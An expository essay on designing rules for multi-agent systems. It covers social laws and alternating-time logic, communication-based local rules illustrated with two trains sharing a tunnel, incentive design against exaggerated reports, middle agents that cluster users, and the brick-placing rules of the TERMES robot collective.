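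*Feasibility* is the problem of deciding whether any behavioural constraint achieves a given objective. *Synthesis* is the problem of producing such a constraint, or answering "no" if none exists. For ATL objectives in general, feasibility is NP-complete, like the search for useful laws in Shoham and Tennenholtz's model. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that synthesis remains NP-complete when the conditions in the law are themselves ATL formulas. Such a law could allow a train to enter only where it has a strategy for getting out. Synthesis also remains NP-complete when the designer looks for several laws at once.

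Feasibility is much easier to check if the objective, like "no crash", describes single states and doesn't mention what can happen later. Such an objective is feasible exactly when all the agents together have a strategy that keeps it true. A model checker that finds this strategy has in effect found a law, because the designer can forbid everything the strategy doesn't use. However, standing still avoids a crash, so this method may well return the ban on all motion.

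The shortcut fails for objectives about abilities. One such objective is that the eastbound train is never in the tunnel but can always get there. Without a law, the trains can satisfy this together if the eastbound train stays away, since it could still drive in at any time. But no law can guarantee it, because a law that ensures the train stays out has to delete every route into the tunnel, and then the train can no longer get there.

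Van der Hoek and colleagues also consider objectives that mention which actions are legal. No law can prevent crashes and leave both trains free to move in every state, but a law can do so for one train. When both trains are waiting, they can crash if both may move, and they are stuck if neither may. A law on these nine states therefore has to pick one train, and it picks the same one every time. It cannot let the train that arrived first go first, because the states don't include the order of arrival.

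Sometimes the designer has a reason to pick one side. Atkinson and Bench-Capon replace the westbound train with a pedestrian, who would be the only one hurt in a collision. If the law makes the train wait, the train loses nothing by breaking it, so the pedestrian has good reason not to rely on it. They conclude that the train should go first, because both then have their own reasons to comply. The relevant difference here is permanent and the designer knows it in advance, but the urgency of a trip can change from day to day.

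### Asking the other train

Luo and colleagues use a simpler version of the tunnel to introduce their communication-based local rules. It has five states. In *q*₀ both trains stand at their entrances, and each can go or wait. If train 1 goes alone, the system moves to *q*₂, and if train 2 goes alone, to *q*₁. From either state, the remaining train can go through, and the system moves to *q*₃, where both have passed safely. If both go at once in *q*₀, they crash and the system moves to *q*₄.

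The rules use three functions:

- The internal function *m*ᵢ assigns to each state a formula, which is the information that agent *i* gives about itself in that state. For example, *m*₁(*q*₀) could be "the urgency of train 1 is high".
- The consultation function *τ*ₐ assigns to each state the set of agents that agent *a* must consult there. In *q*₀ this set is {1, 2} for both trains, since each needs its own urgency as well as the other's.
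- The function *γ*ₐ takes the formulas that agent *a* has collected and returns one action that is available to it in that state.

Agent *a*'s local rule is the pair of *τ*ₐ and *γ*ₐ. The internal function belongs to the agent, and the designer may not know it, so it is not part of the rule. The input of *γ*ₐ is a set of formulas with no record of which agent supplied each one, so each formula has to specify the train it describes. Luo and colleagues define a self-organizing multi-agent system as a concurrent game structure, a list of internal functions and a set of local rules.

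If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the reported urgencies, the rules in *q*₀ are:

- Train 1 goes if *u*₁ ≥ *u*₂, and otherwise waits.
- Train 2 goes if *u*₂ > *u*₁, and otherwise waits.

Suppose train 1 is carrying gravel and reports low urgency, while train 2 has a sick passenger and reports high urgency. Each train collects both reports and finds that *u*₁ is smaller than *u*₂, so train 1 waits and train 2 goes, and the system moves to *q*₁. Train 1 then has the tunnel to itself and follows, and the system reaches *q*₃. With the urgencies reversed, the system reaches *q*₃ through *q*₂ instead.

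The trains can't crash, however urgent their trips are, because exactly one of the conditions *u*₁ ≥ *u*₂ and *u*₂ > *u*₁ is true, so exactly one train goes. This holds for any number of urgency levels, and the designer never has to find out how urgent either trip is.

Each train has two possible urgency levels, so there are four cases. The table compares the report rule, the state-based law "train 1 always first", and the report rule without its tie-break, under which each train goes only if it is strictly more urgent than the other.

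| Urgency of train 1 | Urgency of train 2 | Train 1 always first | Report rule | Report rule without tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Train 1 first | Train 1 first | Both wait |
| High | Low | Train 1 first | Train 1 first | Train 1 first |
| Low | High | Train 1 first, although less urgent | Train 2 first | Train 2 first |
| Low | Low | Train 1 first | Train 1 first | Both wait |

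The state-based law and the report rule are both safe in all four cases. The state-based law sends the less urgent train first in one case, which the report rule never does.

Without the tie-break, equal urgencies lead to deadlock, as Luo and colleagues point out in their work on changing participants. The deadlock persists because an internal function depends only on the state. While both trains wait, the state stays *q*₀, so they give the same reports and reach the same decision at every step. If a designer wants a train to become more urgent the longer it waits, the state has to include the waiting time.

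Letting each train go unless the other is more urgent would be worse, because two equally urgent trains would both go. A tie-break has to treat the trains differently, so in that respect the report rule is no fairer than the law it replaces. In two of the four cases above, train 1 goes first only because the designer chose it. Ties are less frequent on a finer scale. With ten levels of urgency and all combinations equally likely, the tie-break decides one case in ten.

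### What the trains can achieve and what their rules achieve

To reason about such rules, Luo and colleagues change the central operator of ATL. In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩*ψ* is true in a state if coalition *A* has a strategy that makes *ψ* true whatever the other agents do. In their logic, ATL-Γ, the formula ⟨*A*⟩*ψ* is true if *ψ* results when the members of *A* follow their local rules, whatever the other agents do. Γ stands for the set of local rules.

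The definitions differ in one step. To evaluate an ATL formula, one searches for a suitable strategy among all those the coalition could adopt. In ATL-Γ, the rules and the reports already determine what each member of *A* does in each state, so no search is needed. One checks that *ψ* holds in every run of the system in which the members of *A* act this way.

The rule without a tie-break shows why the distinction is useful. Let *ψ* be "eventually both trains have passed", and suppose both trains report high urgency. The ATL formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩*ψ* is true in *q*₀ because the trains have a joint strategy in which train 1 goes and train 2 follows. The ATL-Γ formula ⟨1, 2⟩*ψ* is false because both trains wait forever if they follow their rules. The fault is in the rules, not in the tunnel or the trains. We can't detect it with an ATL formula, which doesn't specify the strategy the trains will use.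 With the tie-break restored, ⟨1, 2⟩*ψ* is also true.

The implication holds in the other direction, because a coalition that succeeds by following its rules has a successful strategy, namely following them. In ATL, a coalition of all the agents can achieve *ψ* exactly when at least one possible run of the system satisfies *ψ*. A complete set of local rules with fixed reports allows only one run from a given state, so in ATL-Γ the coalition achieves *ψ* exactly when that run satisfies it.

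The test of effectiveness for state-based laws lies between these two. The designer deletes the forbidden transitions and checks every remaining run, because agents can usually obey a law made of prohibitions in several ways.

Luo and colleagues describe their local rules as guidance as well as constraints, because an agent that hasn't communicated with the others doesn't know what to do. They exclude rules that place no constraint on an agent. They define when a coalition is independent of the rest of the system in terms of the operator ⟨*A*⟩ and whom the members of *A* consult.

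### How much the designer has to know

Luo and colleagues argue for communication because, they say, state-based rules require complete information about the agents' internals. This is true of the tunnel as they model it. The state *q*₀ contains no information about urgency, so a state-based rule has to send the same train first every time. To pick the more urgent train, the designer would have to know in advance which one that will be.

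But the designer can also write the urgency into the state, as with the battery levels at the door, by splitting *q*₀ into four states, one for each combination of high and low urgency. A state-based rule can then send train 2 first when train 1 has low urgency and train 2 has high urgency, and train 1 first in the other three states. This rule produces the same behaviour as the report rule. To write it, the designer must know that urgency matters and is either high or low, but doesn't need to know how urgent any particular trip is.

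The report rule requires the same knowledge. *γ*ₐ has to return an action for every possible set of reports, so whoever writes it must know which reports are possible. If a train reports "medium" to a rule written for "high" and "low", the rule specifies no action. In their work on changing participants, Luo and colleagues represent this knowledge by giving each agent a set *U*ᵢ of possible internal functions. Replacing a train then means choosing another member of this set, while the structure of states and actions, the rules and the number of agents stay the same. Writing either kind of rule therefore requires knowing the range of the internals but not their actual values.

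The trains do need the actual values at run time, and a camera at the tunnel entrance cannot show how urgent a trip is. Someone who adopts the state-based rule would probably have the trains exchange messages anyway and call this observing the state.

Leaving urgency out of the state also keeps the model small. With three levels of urgency and ten trains, including it would split each original state into 3¹⁰ = 59,049. But to show that the rules are safe for every possible train, the designer still has to cover every combination of reports, either one at a time or with a general argument like the one about *u*₁ ≥ *u*₂ and *u*₂ > *u*₁. Where such an argument exists, it works equally well for the state-based version.

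A train that consults others before acting has no more freedom than one that looks up its action in a table. Once the internal functions are fixed, each state determines the reports and the reports determine the action, so the local rule amounts to an action function. Different internal functions produce different action functions, so a communication-based rule is a family of action functions, and the agents' reports determine which one applies. By contrast, the law of van der Hoek and colleagues leaves both trains free to move or stand still in six of the nine states, or in five if the crash doesn't count.

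### Trains that overstate their urgency

So far both trains have reported their urgency truthfully. Suppose instead that each train's operator wants to go first and doesn't care about the other. Train 1 wins ties, so it always goes first if it reports high urgency. If it reports low urgency, it goes first only when train 2 also reports low. Train 2 goes first only when it reports high urgency and train 1 reports low. So reporting high urgency sometimes helps each train go first and never hurts its chances.

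If both operators work this out, both trains always report high urgency and the tie-break sends train 1 first. The trains still don't crash, but the report rule now has the same result as "train 1 always first", even when train 1 is carrying gravel and train 2 is carrying a sick passenger.

The formal framework cannot detect exaggeration, because Luo and colleagues define the internal function as the information that the agents themselves provide, and the model does not separately represent the agents' true states. A train that exaggerates is treated as another possible train with a different internal function. The designer can therefore prove only that the train *reporting* the greater urgency goes first.

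Whether that is good enough depends on who runs the trains. A single railway company can program all its trains to report truthfully, but if competing companies run them, the designer has to give those companies a reason to report truthfully. This is a problem of mechanism design, which *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) describes as designing a game in which rational players produce the outcome the designer wants. Luo and colleagues regard a set of local rules as a mechanism, but their agents follow the rules even if they could gain by reporting something else.

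In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani combine mechanism design with norms. They write a norm as a rule that certain facts count as a violation, and a sanction as a rule that attaches a consequence to the violation. For example, parking without paying counts as a parking violation, which leads to a fine of 50 euros. Each agent has an ordered list of temporal formulas, each with a payoff, and values a run of the system by the payoff of the first formula the run satisfies. The designer specifies which runs are acceptable for each combination of preferences the agents might have.

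The norms and sanctions implement this specification if, for every such combination, every Nash equilibrium leads to an acceptable run. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. As with the trains' urgency, the designer needs to know the possible preferences but not the actual ones.

In a small example, two agents each show heads or tails, and the designer wants to avoid a state in which two facts, *m*₁ and *m*₂, are both true. Under one combination of preferences, both agents are satisfied only in that state, which they reach when one shows heads and the other tails. Bulling and Dastani add a norm that makes the state a violation and a sanction that removes *m*₁. The rule has the form of a sanction but works here like regimentation, because the mismatched choices no longer lead to any state in the model and become unavailable. The agents therefore end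 up showing the same side.

For the trains, a norm could forbid reporting high urgency on a trip that was not urgent, and fine violations. Someone would have to check the true urgency afterwards, for instance from the freight documents. If going first is worth 10 to an operator with no urgent business and an inspector catches one false report in four, the fine has to exceed 40 to deter false reports. Atkinson and Bench-Capon warn that sanctions are less useful when detection is uncertain. A law helps mainly by letting agents predict what others will do, and an agent that might get away with a violation is again hard to predict.

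A toll can work even if nobody checks the true urgency. Suppose going first is worth 2 to a train on an ordinary trip and 10 to a train on an urgent one. A train pays a toll of 5 whenever it goes first but would have gone second if it had reported low urgency. Under the report rule, this applies to train 1 when both trains report high, and to train 2 when only train 2 does. Paying 5 to go first leaves a train worse off on an ordinary trip and better off on an urgent one, so neither train can gain from a false report, whatever the other reports. To set the toll, however, the designer has to know roughly how much going first is worth on each kind of trip, which the original rule did not require.

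In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) ask whether a given set of norms and sanctions has the intended effect on rational agents, and whether any set with that effect exists. A designer would face both questions in a larger system. For Nash equilibrium, they place these problems at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is at the first level, so the problems are probably even harder than feasibility in ATL.

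*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* studies a related problem in which the designer pays subsidies instead of imposing fines. The designer may want a temporal formula to hold in at least one Nash equilibrium or in all of them. For the tunnel, requiring only one offers little protection, because honest reporting could be one equilibrium while the operators settle into another in which everybody exaggerates.

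### Trains that read different reports

Exaggeration puts the trains in the wrong order but doesn't make them unsafe, because both trains still compare the same two reports. If they compare different reports, they can crash even if no one lies.

Suppose both trips are urgent, both messages get lost, and each train treats a missing report as low urgency. Each train then compares its own high urgency with an assumed low one, and both go. Outdated reports can have the same effect. If both trips change from low to high urgency after the reports arrive, each train may still treat the other's trip as low urgency.

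The framework rules this out by definition. The report *m*ᵢ(*q*) depends only on the agent and the state, so everyone who consults train 1 in *q*₀ gets the same answer, immediately and without fail. The local rules also have no instruction for a train that asks and gets no reply, so a designer with an unreliable radio has to add one.

The safe choice is to treat a missing report as the highest possible urgency. Write *v*₂ for the urgency that train 1 attributes to train 2, and *v*₁ for the urgency that train 2 attributes to train 1. Both trains go only if *u*₁ ≥ *v*₂ and *u*₂ > *v*₁. If neither train underestimates the other, then *v*₂ ≥ *u*₂ and *v*₁ ≥ *u*₁, which together give

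*u*₁ ≥ *v*₂ ≥ *u*₂ > *v*₁ ≥ *u*₁.

This would make *u*₁ greater than itself, so the two trains can never both go. But the trains sometimes wait unnecessarily. If train 1 has low urgency, train 2 has high urgency and the message to train 2 gets lost, both wait until a report gets through. Outdated reports are still dangerous when urgency can rise, unless the trains stick to the reports they have sent until one train has passed.

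A state-based law can fail in a similar way. If the eastbound train fails to detect the westbound train waiting at the other end, it enters, and the two meet in the tunnel. But a camera or a track circuit can locate a train without its cooperation, and the law depends only on where the trains are. The report rule also requires the trains to agree on each train's urgency. A signal box that collected both reports and told each train whether to go would ensure that they agree, but it would be a central controller that the trains depended on for every trip.

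## Middle agents that group users whose interests the designer does not know

A designer can divide the work of collecting reports among several agents, each responsible for only some of the participants, instead of giving it all to one signal box. Fang Wang proposed such a system for information networks in *Self-organising communities formed by middle agents* (2002). A middle agent is a program that stands between users and the information they want. Each user registers with one middle agent and sends it queries. The middle agent looks for suitable sources and learns the user's interests from the queries. Middle agents transfer users among themselves until users with common interests share a middle agent. The aim, according to *Example applications*, a page about DIET Agents, a software platform for systems of this kind, is to automatically cluster users with similar preferences or interests.

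The designer writes the rules before users have made any queries, and so cannot include a rule such as "put Anna and Ben together". The rules can only specify what a middle agent does with the queries it receives. Luo and colleagues use the grouping of users into communities as a practical case for their logic of local rules, in a system with four users and three middle agents.

### From four registrations to two communities

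Suppose a simplified system of that size has users u1 to u4 and middle agents m1 to m3. Users u1 and u2 ask about music, while u3 and u4 ask about sport. At each step, every middle agent collects the queries of its own users and of all users who are with higher-numbered middle agents. It then transfers each of its own users to the highest-numbered middle agent that has somebody interested in the same subject. If that middle agent is itself, the user stays.

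| | m1 | m2 | m3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | u1 (music), u3 (sport) | u2 (music) | u4 (sport) |
| After one step | nobody | u1, u2 (music) | u3, u4 (sport) |

At the start, m1 has two users with nothing in common. It finds another music lover with m2 and another sports fan with m3, so it sends u1 to m2 and u3 to m3. The other two middle agents keep their users because neither finds a match at a higher-numbered agent. No users move after that.

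This works from all 81 possible starting positions and for any interests. Users who share an interest all have the same destination, and those already there stay, so one step brings them together. The designer can prove this without knowing any user's interests. But the rule does not separate users with different interests. If all four asked about different subjects, nobody would move, and u1 and u3 would both stay with m1.

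The numbering serves the same purpose as the tie-break in the tunnel. If every middle agent sent its users wherever it found a match, m1 would send u1 to m2 while m2 sent u2 to m1. The two music lovers would swap places at every step and never meet.

The rule also requires the middle agents to know a lot about each other's users. If m1 knew only about its own two users, it could see that their interests differed, but not where to send them. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2010) studied the effect of this kind of knowledge in a variety of self-organising communities. They proved that mature and optimal communities always form and become stable if the agents act on the collective knowledge of the communities. If agents act only on their individual knowledge, the communities do not always become mature and optimal, and those that do are not always stable.

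Zhu and colleagues also measured in simulations how long communities take to settle. The time depended in complicated ways on the number of agents, community organisers and knowledge categories, and on the amount of knowledge in each category. The small example therefore settles in a single step because its rule is very generous and lets m1 hear from everybody.

### Which agents bring the music lovers together

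In this system, u1 and u2 meet even though no rule mentions their meeting. A designer may want to know which agents the meeting depends on, for instance to find out whether a fault in m3 could prevent it. With a global plan, the designer could find this in the list of who does what. Luo and colleagues instead determine it using definitions that cover both what agents do and whom they consult.

A coalition *A* is *semantically independent* with respect to a result *ψ* if its members ensure *ψ* by following their local rules, whatever the other agents do. The ATL-Γ formula ⟨*A*⟩*ψ* expresses this condition.

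A coalition is an *independent component* in a state if its members consult only coalition members in that state. They may send information to outsiders but take none from them. The coalition is *structurally independent* from a given state if it remains an independent component in every state the system can reach from there while its members follow their rules.

A coalition has *full contribution* to a result if it is both semantically and structurally independent and no smaller coalition within it is both.

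In the tunnel, neither train alone has full contribution to safe passage. A train cannot guarantee safe passage if the other ignores its rule, and it needs to know the other's urgency before it can act. Together the trains meet both conditions, and since neither does so alone, they have full contribution.

For the middle agents, let the result be that at some point u1 and u2 have the same middle agent. Users don't transfer anyone, and each consults only itself. Several coalitions look like plausible candidates:

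| Coalition | Guarantees that u1 and u2 meet | Consults only its own members | Full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | No | No | No |
| m1, m2 | Yes | No | No |
| u1, u2, m1, m2 | Yes | No | No |
| All four users | No | Yes | No |
| All four users, m1, m2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All seven agents | Yes | Yes | No, because m3 is unnecessary |

Agent m1 cannot guarantee the meeting by itself, since m2 could break its rule and send u2 away just as u1 arrives. Together, m1 and m2 can guarantee it whatever m3 does, because m1 sends u1 to m2 and m2 keeps u2. But m1 and m2 need the users' queries to know what to do, so they are not structurally independent.

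Adding the two music lovers gives {u1, u2, m1, m2}, which still isn't an independent component because m1 also hears u3's query. This would be true even if m1 heard u3 only after u1 and u2 had met, because structural independence has to hold in every state that the coalition's runs can visit, including those after the result. The coalition must therefore include u3. It must also include u4, because m1 needs u4's query to find destinations for its users.

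The topic u3 asks about does not affect where m1 sends u1. If u3 switched from sport to chess, u1 and u2 would meet as before. The definition of structural independence counts everyone an agent consults, whether or not their answer affects the result. Under full contribution, a coalition can therefore include members whose reports are irrelevant. To find out which reports matter, a designer has to vary them and see what changes.

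It is more useful to know that m3 is outside the coalition, so u1 and u2 will still meet however m3 breaks its rule. For the two sports fans, the corresponding coalition is all four users with m1 and m3, and m2 is the agent that can break its rule. To have both communities at once, the designer has to rely on all seven agents.

A result can also have more than one coalition with full contribution. If two smoke detectors rely only on their own sensors and either one can set off the alarm, each has full contribution to the alarm sounding. Finding one such coalition therefore does not show that the result would fail without it.

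### Dependence graphs and layers

Luo and colleagues avoid a blind search through every coalition by drawing a dependence graph of who consults whom and dividing the system into layers. Each agent is a point in the graph. If the arrows follow the flow of information, they run from each agent to everyone who consults it, and a coalition is an independent component when no arrow enters it from outside.

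Five agents in a railway depot illustrate the layers. Trains 1 and 2 consult each other about the tunnel. A loading robot consults train 2, a cleaning robot consults no other agent, and an inspection robot consults the loading robot and the cleaning robot.

Agents that consult each other in a circle, directly or through others, have to stay together, so the two trains form one block. Every other agent is a block of its own. Blocks that take no information from other blocks go in the bottom layer, and every other block goes one layer above the highest block it consults:

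| Layer | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Top | Inspection robot |
| Middle | Loading robot |
| Bottom | Trains 1 and 2; cleaning robot |

An independent component that contains a block must also contain every block from which information reaches it. Only six of the 31 non-empty coalitions of the five agents meet this condition: the trains, the cleaning robot, the trains with the cleaning robot, the trains with the loading robot, the trains with both of these robots, and all five agents. The trains and the cleaning robot together count as a component even though no information passes between them, and such combinations are easy to miss when listing components by hand.

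Agents may consult different partners in different states, so the graph can change as the system runs. In the starting state of the middle-agent example, m3 hears only u4, which makes {u4, m3} an independent component. But m1, which is outside that coalition, could break its rule by transferring u1 to m3. Then m3 would also hear u1's query, so {u4, m3} is not structurally independent. Of the example's 128 coalitions, counting the empty one, 36 are independent components in the starting state, but only 23 are structurally independent from that state.

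Sixteen of those 23 coalitions contain no middle agent and cannot transfer anyone. The other seven consist of all four users with one, two or three middle agents. A designer looking for the coalition that brings the music lovers together only has to test these seven, starting with the smallest. None of the three coalitions with a single middle agent guarantees the meeting. Only one coalition with two middle agents does, the one with m1 and m2.

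### What verification costs

One can check semantic independence in much the same way as the effectiveness of a state-based law, by deleting the transitions in which a member of the coalition breaks its local rule and testing the runs that remain. To check structural independence, one goes through the states that these runs visit and looks at whom each member consults there. Both checks take time polynomial in the size of the model.

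Full contribution takes more computation to check because it requires that no smaller coalition will do. Luo and colleagues go through all the subsets of the coalition and check both kinds of independence for each. A coalition of *n* agents has 2ⁿ subsets, so the running time includes a factor of 2ⁿ. The six agents that bring the music lovers together have 64 subsets, but 30 agents have more than a billion. In the journal version, Luo and colleagues call a coalition "fully independent" with respect to a property, and show that this can be verified in exponential time.

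That result is an upper limit, and the definitions allow a much shorter test for minimality. The test removes one member from the coalition, then keeps removing any member that may now have to consult an outsider, until no such member is left. The remaining members form the largest structurally independent coalition possible without the first member. If it cannot guarantee the result, no smaller coalition within it can either, because a smaller coalition leaves more agents free to interfere. Repeating this for each member covers every smaller coalition.

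Discarding a member that has to consult an outsider is safe, because no smaller structurally independent coalition could include that member. In a smaller coalition, fewer agents are bound by their rules, so the system can still reach the state in which the member consults the outsider, and the outsider is still outside the coalition.

With the coalition of four users, m1 and m2, this takes six rounds. Removing any user means removing m1 too, because m1 consults all four, and without m1 nothing guarantees that u1 reaches m2. If m2 is removed, it can keep exchanging u1 and u2 with m1 so that the two users never meet. No smaller coalition works, and the designer has shown this without checking each subset.

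The size of the model is harder to avoid. Four users and three middle agents give 81 possible sets of registrations, but 100 users and ten middle agents give 10¹⁰⁰. DIET Agents reports running another application on its platform, a look-up system for peer-to-peer networks, with 100,000 nodes. No model checker can list the states of a system that large. The argument that all users with the same interest have the same destination works for any number of users, because it doesn't refer to individual states.

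### When the participants change

Users leave and others take their places. Luo and colleagues show how much of the earlier verification a designer can keep when this happens. In their model, only internal functions change, so a user who loses interest in sport and takes up chess also counts as a new participant. The agents whose internal functions stay the same in every state form the *unchanged set*.

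Their first theorem is that a coalition entirely within this set has full contribution to a result in the new system exactly when it had full contribution in the old one. This holds because a structurally independent coalition receives reports only from its own members. If those reports are the same in both systems, so are the members' actions, and the definition of full contribution already allows everyone else to do anything.

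Semantic independence alone may not survive a change in a user's interests. Suppose u1's interest changes from music to chess while m1 and m2 stay the same. Before the change, m1 and m2 could guarantee that u1 and u2 would meet. Now m1 finds no other chess player and keeps u1, so u1 and u2 never meet. This does not contradict the theorem, because m1 and m2 consult the users and so never had full contribution.

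Luo and colleagues prove that a coalition with at least one changed member has full contribution in the new system only if it meets two conditions. First, no coalition made up only of its unchanged members had full contribution in the old system. Second, the coalition is both semantically and structurally independent in the new system, and none of its smaller subsets that include a changed member has both kinds of independence. The designer can skip the subsets without a changed member, because the old results already cover them.

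They illustrate this with a U-shaped railway. Trains 1 and 2 meet at an upper tunnel, as before. Train 2 then leaves the system, but train 1 has to continue down to a lower exit, which train 3 also uses. Wherever two trains cannot pass each other, the more urgent one goes first.

At first train 2 is more urgent than train 1. While train 1 waits at the upper tunnel, train 3 leaves without meeting it. Trains 1 and 2 together have full contribution to each of their departures. Train 3's departure depends on all three trains, because if the other two broke their rules, train 1 could reach the lower exit at the same time as train 3.

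Then the urgencies of trains 1 and 2 change, so that train 1 goes first. It now meets train 3 at the lower exit, and the two have to compare their urgencies. As a result, trains 1 and 2 are no longer structurally independent, although nothing about train 3 has changed. It now takes all three trains to have full contribution to any of the departures, even train 2's, which trains 1 and 2 can still guarantee whatever train 3 does.

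Only train 3 is in the unchanged set, so the designer can reuse the results for train 3 alone and for the empty coalition, but must check the other six of the eight coalitions. Once an agent has changed, reusing results can never avoid more than half of the checks, because each agent belongs to half of all coalitions. If one of seven agents changes, the designer must recheck 64 of the 128 coalitions, and if two change, 96.

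In the middle-agent example, m1 consults all four users, so every coalition with full contribution to a community includes all four. When one user changes, the designer can therefore reuse only findings that some coalition did *not* have full contribution.

Luo and colleagues identify the unchanged set by comparing the old and new internal functions in every state. This takes only polynomial time, but the designer needs both functions, and in an open system the designer may not know the agents' internals. A guarantee that covers all possible interests from the start helps here. If a music lover replaces the sports fan u4, m1 and m2 both send their music lovers to m3, while u3 stays with m1. Users with common interests still end up together, which follows from the general argument. However, m3 now has both u1 and u2 and could separate them by breaking its rule, which it previously had no way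 to do.

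## Robots that build a structure from local rules

Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, modelled TERMES, a system of robots that stack bricks, on mound-building termites. A user specifies only the finished structure, and nobody decides which robot places which brick, or when. The designers chose local rules even though they built and programmed every robot themselves, whereas people who write rules for middle agents can't know what the users will be interested in.

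Werfel and colleagues start with a chosen result and find rules that the parts of a system can follow to produce it. This is the inverse of predicting what a system will do from the rules its parts follow.

The robots' physical abilities limit which rules are possible. A robot carries one square brick at a time and climbs or descends at most one brick's height per step. It can attach a brick only at the level where it is standing, and the brick then stays in place. It can't fit a brick into a one-brick gap between two others, because that takes too much precision.

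### From a finished shape to travel directions

Before construction starts, a program called the compiler turns the desired shape into a map that all the robots carry. The map gives the number of bricks that should end up at each site on the ground. It also has an arrow between every two neighbouring sites, and robots may travel only in the direction of the arrows. They enter at a seed brick, which people put down beforehand, and leave from a site on the outer edge that is one brick high.

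The compiler starts at the seed, picks a neighbouring site and draws arrows in a straight line to the end of that row. Each row then grows outwards from one brick, so robots never close in on a gap from both sides. If the arrows form a cycle, or if a site has no usable way in or out, the compiler goes back to the last arrangement that worked and tries another. It either finds a map or shows that none exists for that seed.

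In the worst case, the time for this search grows exponentially with the number of sites. In *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective*, Deng, Hua and colleagues (2020) avoid the search by working backwards from the exit. Their compiler looks for a site that the robots could have finished last. Such a site doesn't lie between two remaining sites, the rest of the structure stays connected without it, and a robot can get from it to the exit. The compiler points the arrows from all remaining neighbours at this site, removes it and repeats. It can handle structures of up to a million bricks in about a minute.

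It isn't always obvious which structures have a map. Deng and colleagues show two structures that differ in a single site, and the robots can build only one of them. They could build any single site of the other structure, but no order works for all its sites together.

Werfel and colleagues compare the arrows to traffic rules and cite Shoham and Tennenholtz. The arrows work for any number of robots and don't specify timing. However, a new structure needs new arrows, whereas the grid laws work for any targets the robots are given.

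### The test before each brick

Every robot repeats the same loop. It fetches a brick, follows the edge of the structure until it finds the seed, climbs up and follows the arrows. Where the path branches, it may take any branch.

The map calls the sites from which arrows lead to the robot's current site its *parents*, and the sites to which arrows lead from there its *children*. A robot with a brick may add it to the current site if all of these conditions hold:

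- The stack there is still below its final height.
- Each parent's stack is either higher than this one or finished.
- Each child's stack is exactly as high as this one. The robot ignores a child whose final height differs by more than one brick, because no robot will ever cross that step.

If the site passes, the robot moves on to a child and places the brick on the site it has just left.

The robot works out its position on the map by counting sites from the seed, without an overhead camera or satellite positioning. Infrared sensors on its underside read a black and white pattern on the bricks and detect drops, while an accelerometer registers climbs and descents. Ultrasound measures the distance to the structure and detects nearby robots. The robot also stores the heights of the last few stacks it passed, as Petersen (2014) explains in *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots*.

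### Five bricks and two robots

Take a row of four sites with final heights of 1, 2, 2 and 1. The seed already occupies the first, and the arrows lead from there through A and B to C. Two robots take turns:

| Brick | Placed by | Site | Height of seed | Height of A | Height of B | Height of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Robot 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Robot 2 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
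| 3 | Robot 1 | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Robot 2 | C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Robot 1 | B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Robot 1 climbs down from the seed to A, which is bare ground. The seed is higher than A, and B is level with A, so the robot moves on to B and puts its brick on A. When robot 2 arrives, A needs another brick but fails the test because B is now lower. Robot 2 continues to B, which passes, and adds its brick there. A and B are now level again, so robot 1 can put the second brick on A. Robot 2 then finds A finished and B higher than C, so it puts a brick on C, and robot 1 can then finish B.

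If robot 1 broke down at the brick supply after its first trip, robot 2 would place the other four bricks in the same order.

Suppose instead that after the first brick, robot 2 puts its brick on C. B is now a gap between two bricks. To fill it, a robot would have to force a brick into a space one brick wide while working from ground level, but C is no longer at ground level. Since the robots never remove bricks, the structure can't be finished. The condition on parents prevents this mistake, because B is neither higher than C nor finished.

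The condition on children prevents another mistake, in which robot 2 stands on the seed and puts its brick on A. A would then be two bricks high next to bare ground, and no robot could climb down to B.

When paths branch, the robots can place bricks in more than one order. In a two-by-two square of sites, each one brick high, the arrows lead from the seed to its two neighbours and from both of them to the opposite corner. The robots can fill the neighbours in either order, but they must fill both before the corner. In simulations of a larger structure, Werfel and colleagues also got the same final result when the order of placement differed.

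### Why construction doesn't stall

Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following these rules will complete any structure for which the compiler has found a map. The test prevents impassable cliffs and gaps that no robot can fill. But a test that forbids too much could stop construction, so the proof also has to show that at least one unfinished site always passes until the structure is complete.

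When a robot may not add a brick to an unfinished site, a neighbouring site is blocking it and also needs another brick. A blocking child has a lower stack than the site it blocks, and a blocking parent has a stack of equal height. That neighbour may be blocked by another, and so on, forming a chain along which the stacks never get higher. The chain could return to an earlier site only if every step in the loop led to a parent of equal height, but the arrows would then form a cycle, which the compiler doesn't allow. Since the structure is finite, the chain must end at a site where a robot may place a brick.

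The guarantee assumes that the robots move and place bricks without error and that they stay far enough apart to avoid working on neighbouring sites. It also doesn't cover how long construction will take.

### Coordination through the structure

A train at the tunnel has to request information from the other train about how urgent its trip is, but a TERMES robot gets the information it needs from the bricks. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, in which individuals respond to changes others have made in their shared surroundings. In Petersen's example, a termite finds soil that another termite has deposited and adds more, until together they have built a pillar.

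A robot can also use nearby bricks to infer what is at sites it can't see. On an unbranched path that is one brick high throughout, a brick at site 60 means that sites 1 to 59 have bricks too, because the rules would otherwise have forbidden any robot to place it. This inference is valid only if every robot has obeyed the rules.

Robots can also use bricks as deliberate markers. In another program by Werfel and colleagues, the robots build a main path with side paths of random length. A robot closes a side path by putting a second brick on top of it, and robots that arrive later do not extend it.

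Each robot signals directly to others nearby by emitting ultrasound pulses once a second, which let them detect it and wait. The pulses contain no information about bricks. Where two branches merge, one robot needs the right of way. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2011), in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, leave open whether the robots should settle this by communicating or by a convention like the ones drivers use at intersections.

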